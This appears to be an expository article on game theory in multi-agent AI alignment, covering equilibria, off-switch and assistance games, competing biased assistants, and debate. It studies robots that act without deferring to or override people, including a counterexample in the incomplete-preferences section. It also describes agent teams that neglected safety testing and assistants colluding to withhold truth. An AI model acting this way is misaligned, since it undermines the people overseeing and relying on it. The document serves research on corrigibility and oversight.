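# Game-theoretic equilibria in multi-agent AI alignment, and why incomplete preferences and limited computation make them hard to formulate

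## What an equilibrium is and what it assumes about the players

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each participant, from which nobody gains by changing their own strategy alone. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, use equilibria to work out what AI agents will do when they assist a person, argue against one another, compete or cooperate. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao et al., 2026) surveys this work, with examples ranging from contests between an attacker and a defender of a language model to games in which groups of people misreport their preferences to sway a model.

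The standard definitions of equilibrium assume that every player can rank all possible outcomes and find its best strategy. People and AI systems often can do neither, so it matters which parts of the theory still hold without these assumptions.

### A game with three equilibria

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a set of players, a finite list of pure strategies (definite courses of action) for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a real number to every combination of strategies. The players act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions.

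Suppose two AI assistants must each book a day for a meeting between their employers, and cannot contact each other. The first assistant's employer would rather meet on Tuesday, and the second's on Monday. If the assistants book different days, there is no meeting, and a wasted Tuesday booking is worse than a wasted Monday one. In each cell below, the first number is the first assistant's payoff and the second number is the second assistant's. The numbers come from one of Nash's examples, which he presented without a story.

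| | Second picks Monday | Second picks Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| **First picks Monday** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **First picks Tuesday** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

A player's best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any of the player's other strategies, given what the others do. If the second assistant picks Monday, the first gets 1 from Monday and −4 from Tuesday, so Monday is its best response. If the second picks Tuesday, the first does best with Tuesday. The same is true with the roles reversed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. "Both Monday" and "both Tuesday" are therefore Nash equilibria.

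There is a third equilibrium, in which both assistants use mixed strategies. A player using a mixed strategy picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities and cares about the average, or expected, payoff. Suppose the first assistant picks Monday with probability p. The second then expects 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from Monday and −4p + (1 − p) = 1 − 5p from Tuesday. It has reason to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at p = 1/4. By the same calculation, the second assistant must pick Monday with probability 3/8. Each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs and not on its own. In this equilibrium the assistants miss each other about 44% of the time, and each expects to lose 1/4.

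This small game has three equilibria with quite different payoffs, and the definition doesn't favour any of them. Working out which one the players will reach is the problem of equilibrium selection. Nash noted that in empirical tests people tended toward the first, which is "both Monday" here. A plausible reason is that players lose little by wasting a Monday, but that reason is not part of the definition.

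### Other kinds of game and equilibrium

A zero-sum game is a two-player game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. An opponent who can foresee a fixed choice will beat it, but a player who chooses heads or tails with equal probability has an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does. This guaranteed payoff is the minimax value of the game. Each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and if the two players take their strategies from different equilibria, those strategies still form an equilibrium. In the meeting game, by contrast, combining strategies from different equilibria can leave one assistant waiting on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

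A dominant strategy is best for a player whatever the others do, so a player who has one does not need to predict the others' choices. The meeting game has no dominant strategy.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy first and a follower best-responds to it. If the first assistant can book Tuesday and announce it, the second will book Tuesday too, and the first gets its preferred outcome. Cai and colleagues note that the leader's calculation assumes it knows which best response the follower will choose when several are equally good.

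A correlated equilibrium needs a mediator or a signal. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that every player knows and tells each player only its own action, and no player gains by disobeying. In the meeting game, a coin toss that sends both assistants to Monday or both to Tuesday is a correlated equilibrium. It gives each an expected payoff of 1.5, which they cannot both get by randomising independently.

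A Bayesian game models players who do not know one another's payoffs. Each player has a type, such as "prefers Monday", which only that player observes, and all players share a probability distribution over types. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each type the player might have. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, on average over the types the others might have.

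### Nash's existence theorem

Every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. Nash proved this in about a page in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). His second proof, from 1951, is longer but makes it easier to see where each assumption is used.

The following procedure turns any set of mixed strategies, one per player, into another by shifting probability toward pure strategies that would have done better. For each player and each pure strategy, it computes how much the player would gain by switching to that strategy while the others keep theirs, counting the gain as zero if the switch doesn't help. It then adds each gain to the probability of the corresponding strategy and divides by one plus the player's total gains, so that the probabilities again sum to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, guarantees that a continuous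 procedure of this kind leaves at least one set of mixed strategies unchanged.

At an unmoved point all the gains must be zero. At least one of the pure strategies a player uses does no better than the player's current average, so its gain is zero. If any of the player's other strategies had a positive gain, the division would shrink this one's probability, and the point would move. Since no player gains by switching, the point is an equilibrium.

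The gains are differences between payoffs, so the proof needs real-valued utility to define them. If a player cannot put outcomes on a single numerical scale, these differences are undefined.

Using Brouwer's theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists requires continuity. Finite games meet this requirement because expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities players assign to their strategies. With infinitely many strategies, payoffs may not be continuous, and a player may have no best choice. For example, a player who receives x for naming any number x below 1, but nothing for naming 1, can always do better by naming a number closer to 1. Glicksberg (1952) proved the minimax result for zero-sum games with infinitely many strategies by requiring continuous payoffs.

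Freedom to randomise matters because Brouwer's theorem applies to a space without gaps or holes, such as the set of all mixed strategies, but not to a list of pure strategies. Without randomising, the coin-matching game has no equilibrium, since one of the two players always wants to switch. The guarantee that an equilibrium exists therefore does not cover an AI agent that always acts the same way in the same situation or, in practice, one whose random choices its opponent can predict.

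The theorem does not guarantee that players can find the equilibrium. Nash solved a three-player poker game with a deck of only high and low cards, and then remarked that the mathematical work grows rapidly with the complexity of the game.

### Completeness, and three things that are easy to confuse

The payoff numbers stand for preferences, and not all preferences have numbers that fit them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 which ones do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out, their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known chances, and has four axioms:

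- Completeness: for any options A and B, the player finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

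A player whose preferences satisfy all four behaves as if maximising the expected value of a real-valued utility. The player's preferences over gambles determine the relative spacing of the utilities. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

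Completeness is probably the hardest of the four to defend, though it seems harmless. In the encyclopedia's example, a thoughtful person may have no view on whether it is better to make two more people literate or to have two more people live to sixty. One reply is that preferences are just dispositions to choose, so completeness holds automatically because a person must choose something. By the same reasoning, any AI system would have complete preferences because it always outputs something. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice, and a forced choice can occur without one.

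Preferences are incomplete when they leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, with neither outcome judged better and the two not judged equally good. Two such outcomes are incomparable. Indifference is the judgment that two outcomes are equally good. We can distinguish indifference from incomparability by slightly improving one of the outcomes. Suppose a person has no preference between teaching two people to read and extending two people's lives. If the person is indifferent, they should prefer teaching three people to read over extending two lives. If they still have no preference, the original pair was incomparable.

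Incomplete information is uncertainty about the other players, which is a separate problem from incomplete preferences and limited computation. Bayesian games model it. A player can rank every outcome and still not know what the opponent wants. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems in which a supervising agent delegates subtasks. The supervisor may not know what kind of agent it has delegated to (adverse selection, in economics), and it may not see what the agent does afterwards (moral hazard). More information would help with both problems, but it would not give a ranking to someone who doesn't have one.

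Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a utility theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume completeness. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, later showed that, under the remaining standard axioms and a technical condition on the prizes, a set of utility functions can represent an incomplete preference. One option is at least as good as another when every function in the set ranks it at least as high. Each function gives a completion, which is a full ranking that keeps every comparison in the incomplete one and settles the rest. Many decision theorists ask only that a rational person's preferences have some completion. But Nash's proof requires one number per player and outcome, so a game with vector payoffs, which have several components and no fixed exchange rate between them,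 needs its own definition of equilibrium.

### Bounded agents

A bounded agent has limited time, memory or computing power for choosing its strategy, so it may miss its best response even if its preferences are complete. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) measure the shortfall by where an agent's payoff falls between the worst and the best it could get, given what the others do. If the second assistant is certain to pick Tuesday, the first can get anything from −1 to 2. A strategy that picks Tuesday nine times in ten earns 1.7 on average, which is nine tenths of the way up that range, so they call it an ε-best response with ε = 0.1. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, every agent's strategy is an ε-best response to the others' strategies.

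The measure doesn't describe how the agent goes wrong. Quantal response is a more specific model, in which the agent is more likely to choose better options but may still choose worse ones.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that nearly perfect players are not guaranteed to land near a perfect equilibrium, though in some games they do. However small the permitted error, there is a game in which exact best responses give everybody the ideal payoff, but near-best responses allow an outcome close to the worst. In that outcome, each agent does almost as well as it can given the other's poor choice, but even the best response would yield close to nothing.

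### Stable does not mean good

Even flawless players can reach a bad outcome. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two AI agents working for different firms share a slow server. Each can cooperate by holding back its requests or defect by flooding the server.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is a dominant strategy because it yields 5 rather than 3 if the other firm cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other firm defects. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, where each firm gets 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. A mediator cannot help, because a firm told to cooperate always gains by disobeying. Committing first does not help either, because the other firm would respond to a commitment to cooperate by defecting, leaving the leader with 0. The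 equilibrium is stable only in the sense that neither firm gains by deviating alone. The definition does not consider whether players would gain by deviating together.

This is a large part of why alignment has to be studied with more than one player, and not only as the familiar problem of whether one machine does what one person wants. Sourbut and colleagues study delegation games, in which several people (the principals) each hand their decisions to a machine (the agent), and the agents then play against one another. The agents have one set of payoffs over the same actions and the principals have another. A control failure occurs when an agent does not act on its principal's preferences. A cooperation failure occurs when agents that do act on them still reach a poor outcome together.

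Their example has two self-driving cars choosing between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront, but if both take the same road, each loses 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. If a passenger would rather see the sea and the car takes the autobahn, that is a control failure. If the cars instead follow the payoffs above, the autobahn is dominant, so both take it and get 3 each, although they would average 4 by taking different roads. Making each car follow its own payoffs more closely would not change this outcome.

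The gap can be far wider than this. In their proof, Sourbut and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs such as 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents share their principals' preferences exactly and never err, but the only equilibrium still loses 98% of the distance between the worst and the ideal average payoff. The outcome can also be bad when the agents have nearly identical preferences. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, both receive roughly the lower one, and the lower bidder earns a small bonus. With many possible prices, the bonus becomes trivial and the players want almost the same thing, yet each gains by slightly undercutting the other until both name the lowest price.

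One could fairly object that agents good at cooperating would sign a contract or agree on a signal, and would then no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Sourbut and colleagues accept this, so they measure the agents' collective ability to cooperate separately from the payoffs. They bound the principals' losses in terms of how well each agent's goals match its principal's, how well each agent plays, and how well the agents work together. In simulations on random games with about ten outcomes, the principals did better as each of these measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability in these games, perhaps because coordination is easy in games that small.

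Experiments with teams of language models give some evidence that the concern is practical. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent and eight coding agents, all running on the same Anthropic model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. No program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal in their instructions. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's. The same model's gap was only 3 points on a second task, a news recommender, so the result on one task predicts little about the result on another. On the sepsis task, agents in teams tested the assembled program and repaired the harm they found less often than single agents did, and these lapses statistically accounted for most of the gap.

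This cooperation failure differs from the prisoner's dilemma because the agents shared a goal and had nothing to gain from defecting. Each tended to stay within its own part of the work and leave the safety of the whole system to the others. Having the agents review one another's code did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to give every agent a written safety specification.

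## AI assistants that do not know what a person wants

A machine can fail to act on a person's preferences because nobody managed to write them down. One response is to build a machine that pursues the person's goal but does not initially know what that goal is, which gives it a reason to find out.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turned this idea into a game between a person and a robot, where the robot can be any AI system that acts. Researchers now call this an assistance game. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. Only the person observes θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, which the person also knows. This makes it a Bayesian game in which θ is the person's type.

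Because the person and the robot share a payoff, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although neither is written into the rules. Older methods infer a goal from the behavior of someone who acts as if alone. In an assistance game, the person may deliberately choose a less direct action because the robot learns more from it.

Finding the best pair of strategies is usually intractable, since the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a class of games in which one round of best responses is enough, because further rounds change nothing. The process starts with a person who acts as if alone and a robot that interprets her actions on that assumption. The person then best-responds to that robot by teaching it, and the robot best-responds to her teaching.

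In one example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second can take it at the side or on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape and places her block at the side. If the robot assumes she is acting as if alone, this is weak evidence, because someone who wanted the second shape would do the same half the time. A robot that gave the first shape a probability of b now gives it 2b/(1 + b). If b is 1/4, the new probability is only 0.4, so the robot completes the second shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person can do nothing at this point to correct the robot, even though it has the right objective and is uncertain about it.

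A robot that expects the person to be teaching it draws a stronger conclusion from a block placed at the side. It concludes that the person wants the first shape, because someone teaching it the second would have put the block on top, which only that shape allows. But someone who isn't teaching, wants the second shape and happens to place a block at the side will then get the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least leaves the person able to achieve every goal.

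### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action but does not know what the action is worth to the person. It can act immediately, without asking her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

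Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | −5 | 0.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational person | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability e | 4(1 − e) | −5e | 2.4 − 4.4e |

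A rational person blocks the action exactly when it is bad, so deferring to them keeps the gain from a good action and avoids the loss from a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring helps for the same reason that free information does, which is that the choice can then depend on whether the action is good.

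The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about the action. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would be a gamble between acting and switching off, and could not beat the better of the two. In the example, deferring at e = 0.5 yields 0.2, halfway between 0.4 for acting and 0 for switching off. Deferring beats acting only when e is below about 0.45, so that 2.4 − 4.4e exceeds 0.4.

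That is a generous allowance for error, but it shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the probability that the action is good rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the robot should defer only to someone who errs less than about 12% of the time. At 0.99, the limit is just over 1%. A robot that is certain should defer only to a person who never errs, and even then it gains nothing by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, which seems right in their example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. However, a robot that is confident but wrong makes the same calculation, so it can fail to defer when it should.

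A fixed error rate is crude, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the paper's own model, the person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more error. With β = 2, she wrongly blocks the good action about 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one about 8% of the time. Deferring to her is then worth about 1.96.

This game has other equilibria besides the one in which the robot defers to a rational person. Suppose the person's strategy is to block good actions and allow bad ones. The robot's best response is to act at once, because deferring to her would give −2. She then never gets to choose, so she gains nothing by changing her strategy, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium worth 0.4 instead of 2.4. Game theorists usually exclude such cases by requiring each player's choice to be optimal even at points that the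 game does not reach. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires this in Bayesian games, and also requires players to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule where they can.

### The person's choices as a message

The off-switch game does not model how the robot forms its beliefs. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) recast it as a Bayesian game in which chance determines whether the person is rational and whether the robot is uncertain. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that this version models an irrational person as deliberately picking the worst option, and that its robot never learns.

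They use a signalling game instead, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed one acts on it. It proceeds as follows:

1. Chance draws the person's type, which consists of a utility function and the random errors she will make.
2. The person sends a message, which is a set of her past choices between options.
3. The robot uses these choices to update its beliefs about her utility function, and finds a new option that it expects her to prefer to the status quo.
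4. The robot implements the new option, leaves things as they are, or defers to her.
5. If it defers, she accepts the new option or switches the robot off and keeps the status quo.

In a customer service example, an employee of an online shop has to decide whether to refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back to inspect it. The robot has seen how the employee ranked such options before, and may suggest something better than what she was about to do.

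Whether the robot should defer depends on the person's rationality and on its own uncertainty about her utility.

| | Robot is certain | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Person is rational** | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| **Person is bounded** | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the sizes of the uncertainty and the errors |

If the person is rational, deferring to her yields the better option in every case the robot considers possible. The average value of deferring is therefore at least as high as that of always choosing either option, so the robot stays under supervision. A bounded person sometimes chooses the worse option. A robot that is certain which option is better can then only lose by deferring. An uncertain robot can also gain, because she may know something that it doesn't, and this gain may outweigh the loss from her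 mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a robot will accept supervision from a bounded person only if it models its own uncertainty.

A robot can be certain in its calculations without knowing what a person wants. Suppose it replaces a gamble between +4 and −5 with the gamble's expected value, 0.4, and treats that number as a fact. It then has no reason to consult anyone who might err, even though consulting a person who errs 20% of the time is worth 1.52. Many machine-learning systems estimate preferences this way, with a single number per option.

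Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy choices from it, and computed the robot's best decision. Robots with only a point estimate of the utility never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Three ways of approximating that uncertainty led to fairly similar decisions, though some required more computation than others. This is encouraging for robots with limited computation, because exact Bayesian updating often requires too much of it.

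If communicating burdens the person at all, a robot that is certain of what the person wants never defers, even to a rational person. The guarantee also requires the robot to share the person's beliefs about the world, or at least know them. Benavoli and colleagues concede that it fails if the two hold different beliefs, since they can want the same things and still disagree about what to do.

A person in this game has no reason to lie about her preferences, because the robot would then serve preferences she doesn't have. That changes when the robot serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people choose among options and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Each person may gain by making misleading choices that steer the robot toward the outcome they prefer. Results from voting theory suggest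 that designers can't remove this incentive in general. In this game, though, a person who misleads the robot has to take worse options while doing so.

### Forcing a choice between incomparable options

So far the person has had a single utility function, so her preferences have been complete. Benavoli and colleagues argue that if her preferences are incomplete and the robot's designers force her to choose anyway, she will look irrational to the robot even if she isn't.

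Suppose she judges options by two standards with no fixed exchange rate between them, such as cost to the shop and fairness to the customer. Option x is better than option y by 3 on the first standard and worse by 2 on the second, so she finds them incomparable. According to the argument, if she has to choose, she puts some weight w on the first standard and 1 − w on the second, and w varies between occasions. She picks x whenever w is above 0.4. If w averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she will pick x about 84% of the time and y the rest. If x were better on both standards, she would pick it every time, whatever the weight.

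More generally, let x beat y by d₁ on the first standard and d₂ on the second, with a minus sign for a loss, and let the weight have mean t and standard deviation τ. The probability that she picks x is then approximately

Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This has the same form as the formula for a bounded person with a single utility function, except that the noise now depends on the pair of options. A robot that assumes complete preferences will therefore read her reversals as mistakes. If it is also certain of her utility, it will never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of collecting preferences for language models, in which raters must pick one of two answers, is "flawed from the start".

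How irrational she looks depends on how much her weight varies from one choice to the next. If she always used the same weight, her choices would be perfectly consistent, and the robot would learn one completion of her preferences and mistake it for her actual preferences. That is a different failure, and it gives the robot no reason to stop deferring. A robot that is uncertain may well keep consulting someone who seems to err 16% of the time, as the robot in the off-switch example did at error rates of up to 45%. Forced choices therefore weaken the case for deference, but they remove it entirely only if the robot is certain.

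The proposed remedy lets the person answer that two options are incomparable, and gives the robot a vector payoff with one component per standard. The robot compares its actions by dominance, where one action dominates another if it is better on every standard. If the robot defers, the person accepts the new option only if it dominates the status quo. Benavoli and colleagues state that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, and that this recovers the earlier result.

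A rule that requires only an undominated action is weaker than one that requires an optimal action. An optimal action is at least as good as every alternative, whereas an action is undominated if no alternative is better by every standard. If the robot knows that the new option and the status quo are incomparable, deferring and acting at once are both undominated and neither is optimal, so the weaker rule allows the robot to act without asking first.

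Deferring can even be dominated if the robot is uncertain. Suppose the robot thinks a new option is equally likely to gain 3 on the first standard and lose 1 on the second, or to do the reverse, while the person knows which is true. She sees a trade-off either way and keeps the status quo, so deferring is worth 0 on both standards. Acting at once has an expected gain of 1 on both, so it dominates deferring. The robot would then override a rational person in the kind of case where incomplete preferences were meant to protect her choice.

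The published proof does not account for this because it treats each standard separately, as if deferring always produced the better value on each. When the person faces a trade-off, deferring leaves the status quo in place instead. The counterexample also works with more than two possibilities, including the normally distributed beliefs that the paper uses. Benavoli and colleagues limit their results to cases where one action is strictly better, and say that the robot otherwise takes no action. The counterexample is within that limit, because acting is strictly better by the robot's own calculation.

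Incomplete preferences can also favour supervision. By the same proposition, a robot that is certain what a boundedly rational person wants always has a better option than deferring to them. This need not hold when the person judges outcomes by two standards and has no fixed way to trade one off against the other. Suppose a new option gains 3 on one standard and loses 1 on the other, compared with the status quo. Deferring produces a random mixture of the new option and the status quo. Neither is better than the mixture on both standards, so the robot can still reasonably defer.

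One possible repair is to let the robot act without asking only if it is nearly sure that the new option dominates the status quo. It would then have to ask in the counterexample. Letting people report incomparability still seems a good idea, since it stops the robot from mistaking a trade-off for an error, but it needs a decision rule that uses the report. The same paper proposes that a shutdown instruction should take absolute priority over any task, which belongs with the designs for accepting shutdown discussed later.

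### Several misaligned assistants competing for one user

An assistance game assumes that the robot's designers have given it the person's payoff as its own. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Collina, Goel and colleagues ask what happens if nobody can build such an assistant but the user can consult several that are misaligned in different ways.

In the model, a user must choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she doesn't fully know. The assistants have relevant information, and each has its own utility function over what she does. The assistants first commit to conversation rules, which are policies for what to say in any situation, much as a company commits to a model by releasing it. The user sees these rules, talks to the assistants and acts. This is a Stackelberg game with several leaders, and the result concerns the Nash equilibria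 among those leaders.

The main condition is that the user's utility function lies close to the convex hull of the assistants' utility functions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In symbols, there must be weights w₁ to wₖ that are not negative and sum to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and state of the world y

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε.

Here u is the user's utility and the U's are the assistants' utilities, all on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε measures the remaining misalignment. No single assistant's utility has to be close to the user's, and the user doesn't need to know the weights.

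Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Each model scores treatments by how good they are but adds a bonus for its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company has a model and the bonuses are equal, averaging the models gives every drug the same bonus, so the bonuses don't change the ranking.

The condition could also hold because developers all aim at the user's utility but err in random directions. This may take many assistants, however. With 10 actions and 10 states, the paper's bound is 415 independent assistants for a 95% chance of reaching ε = 0.1. There are far fewer developers than that, and their errors are unlikely to be independent if they use similar data and methods.

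In equilibrium, the user gets at least what one perfectly aligned assistant would give her, minus 2ε, provided that an aligned assistant could tell her which action is best. To prove this, suppose one assistant switches to the conversation rule an aligned assistant would use. The user then learns her best action, and the outcome is the same whichever assistant switches. In equilibrium, no assistant gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities doesn't rise either. That average follows the user's utility to within ε before and after the switch, so she gets at most 2ε less in equilibrium than an aligned assistant would give her.

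This result requires competition, as one of the paper's examples shows. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. She gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor gets 2 for convicting the guilty, 1 for convicting the innocent and 0 for any acquittal. A defence lawyer gets 2 for acquitting the innocent, 1 for acquitting the guilty and 0 for any conviction. The judge's payoff is the sum of the other two, so the condition holds exactly after a rescaling that doesn't affect this guarantee.

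Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on the prior odds alone. The defence lawyer reports all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. A defendant reported as innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for the judge to acquit. The judge's expected payoff is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without hearing either lawyer. This is not an equilibrium, because the prosecutor could double his expected payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing the truth. The judge would then get the full 2.

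In a second version of the game, the user evaluates all the assistants and then uses only the one that serves her best. The same bound holds even if an aligned assistant could not tell her the best action. If she were getting less than the bound, any assistant could get her to choose it by offering the aligned conversation rule, and at least one would gain by doing so.

### A user who chooses imperfectly

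The first version can break down if an aligned assistant could give the user only approximate information. When two actions are nearly tied, a tiny difference in what she hears can change which one she takes, so it may matter which assistant informed her. Collina and colleagues deal with this by having her choose by quantal response. If μ(a) is the payoff she expects from action a, she picks a with probability

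P(a) = exp(λμ(a)) / Σ exp(λμ(b)),

where the sum runs over all her available actions b. With λ = 0 she chooses completely at random, and as λ grows she approaches a best response. With two actions, this is the formula for the error-prone person in the off-switch game, with λ = 1/β. Small changes in her beliefs now make only small changes in her behaviour.

Choosing this way costs her something, but on average no more than ln|A|/λ, where |A| is the number of actions. With 10 actions and λ = 50, the loss is at most 0.046. The user also commits to reporting her honest estimates at every round of conversation. In any equilibrium among the assistants, her expected payoff is then at least

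OPT − 2ε − (estimation error) − ln|A|/λ,

where OPT is what she would get if she knew everything the assistants know. This version needs a further condition, roughly that her own information becomes less valuable once she has theirs.

The estimation error falls as the conversation gets longer, but it rises with λ, so she can't make both of the last two terms small just by choosing more precisely. By the paper's formula, a user with two actions needs more than 10²⁰ rounds of conversation to keep the last two terms below 0.3 in total. This is a worst-case bound, and real conversations may do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

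### Where the guarantee stops

The most serious gap in the guarantee is a bias that all the assistants share. Suppose each assistant has the user's utility plus a bonus of 0.3 for one action, such as renewing a subscription. No weighted average of their utilities removes the bonus. The smallest possible ε is 0.15, so the guarantee allows a loss of 0.3, the full size of the bias. This would happen if the developers all profited from the same behaviour, or if their training methods all produced the same flaw.

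The equilibrium also rules out only gains an assistant could make by acting alone. The argument no longer applies if assistants can pay one another to keep quiet, or retaliate later against one that reveals the truth. Collina and colleagues note that their analysis assumes commitment to fixed conversation rules, which suits today's AI models better than agents that remember and adapt. It also assumes that the assistants all have the same information and only talk, while the user acts, so the guarantee does not cover an assistant that takes actions itself.

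It also requires the assistants to reach an equilibrium, which is computationally hard even in simpler games, and the user to draw the correct conclusions from what they tell her. She has a single utility function, so the model does not cover incomplete preferences or groups of users who want different things.

### Tests of the hull condition and the equilibria

Collina and colleagues tested the convex-hull condition by comparing weighted combinations of language models with the best single model. They used mean squared error to measure how closely each matched a target.

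In the first test, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini played an ordinary person and scored 1,000 moral scenarios. These scores served as the user's utility. The assistants were the same model with 100 rewordings of the same prompt. The best weighted average of their scores had about 52% less error than the best single assistant. This is weak evidence about people, since the same model played both the user and the assistants, with only small differences in the prompt.

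The second test used real film ratings, averaged over many viewers, as the target, and the reduction was about 71%. A plain average of all 100 assistants did worse than the best single one, so the weights matter. Results were similar for both tasks when the assistants had more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or fans of different film genres.

A third test compared nine language models with individual respondents to US opinion polls, using 50 respondents per survey panel. The best combination of the models with non-negative weights consistently matched the respondents better than any single model did. This is the most relevant of the three tests because it uses real individuals and existing models. The theorem requires the error to be small for every action and state, but all three tests measure average error, which a combination can halve while still being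 far off in an important case.

The paper also computed equilibria directly for the version in which the user picks one assistant. These were small games with up to six assistants, and they used tables of payoffs instead of language models. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user's payoff was never below the theoretical bound. It was well above the bound in most cases, but in some it equaled the bound with ε above zero, so the 2ε loss can occur. Adding assistants generally raised her worst-case payoff, and in most of the games, going from one assistant to two was enough for a significant gain.

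## Two AI systems debating before a weaker judge

The competing assistants in the previous section protected the user only if their biases happened to balance out. In a debate, designers make two AI systems direct opponents. They argue before a judge who may know much less than they do, and each is rewarded only if it wins.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. It has four steps:

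1. Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
4. Each debater's payoff is its probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination. If both debaters are strong, one line of argument is evidence about all the others, because either debater would have taken a better line if there had been one.

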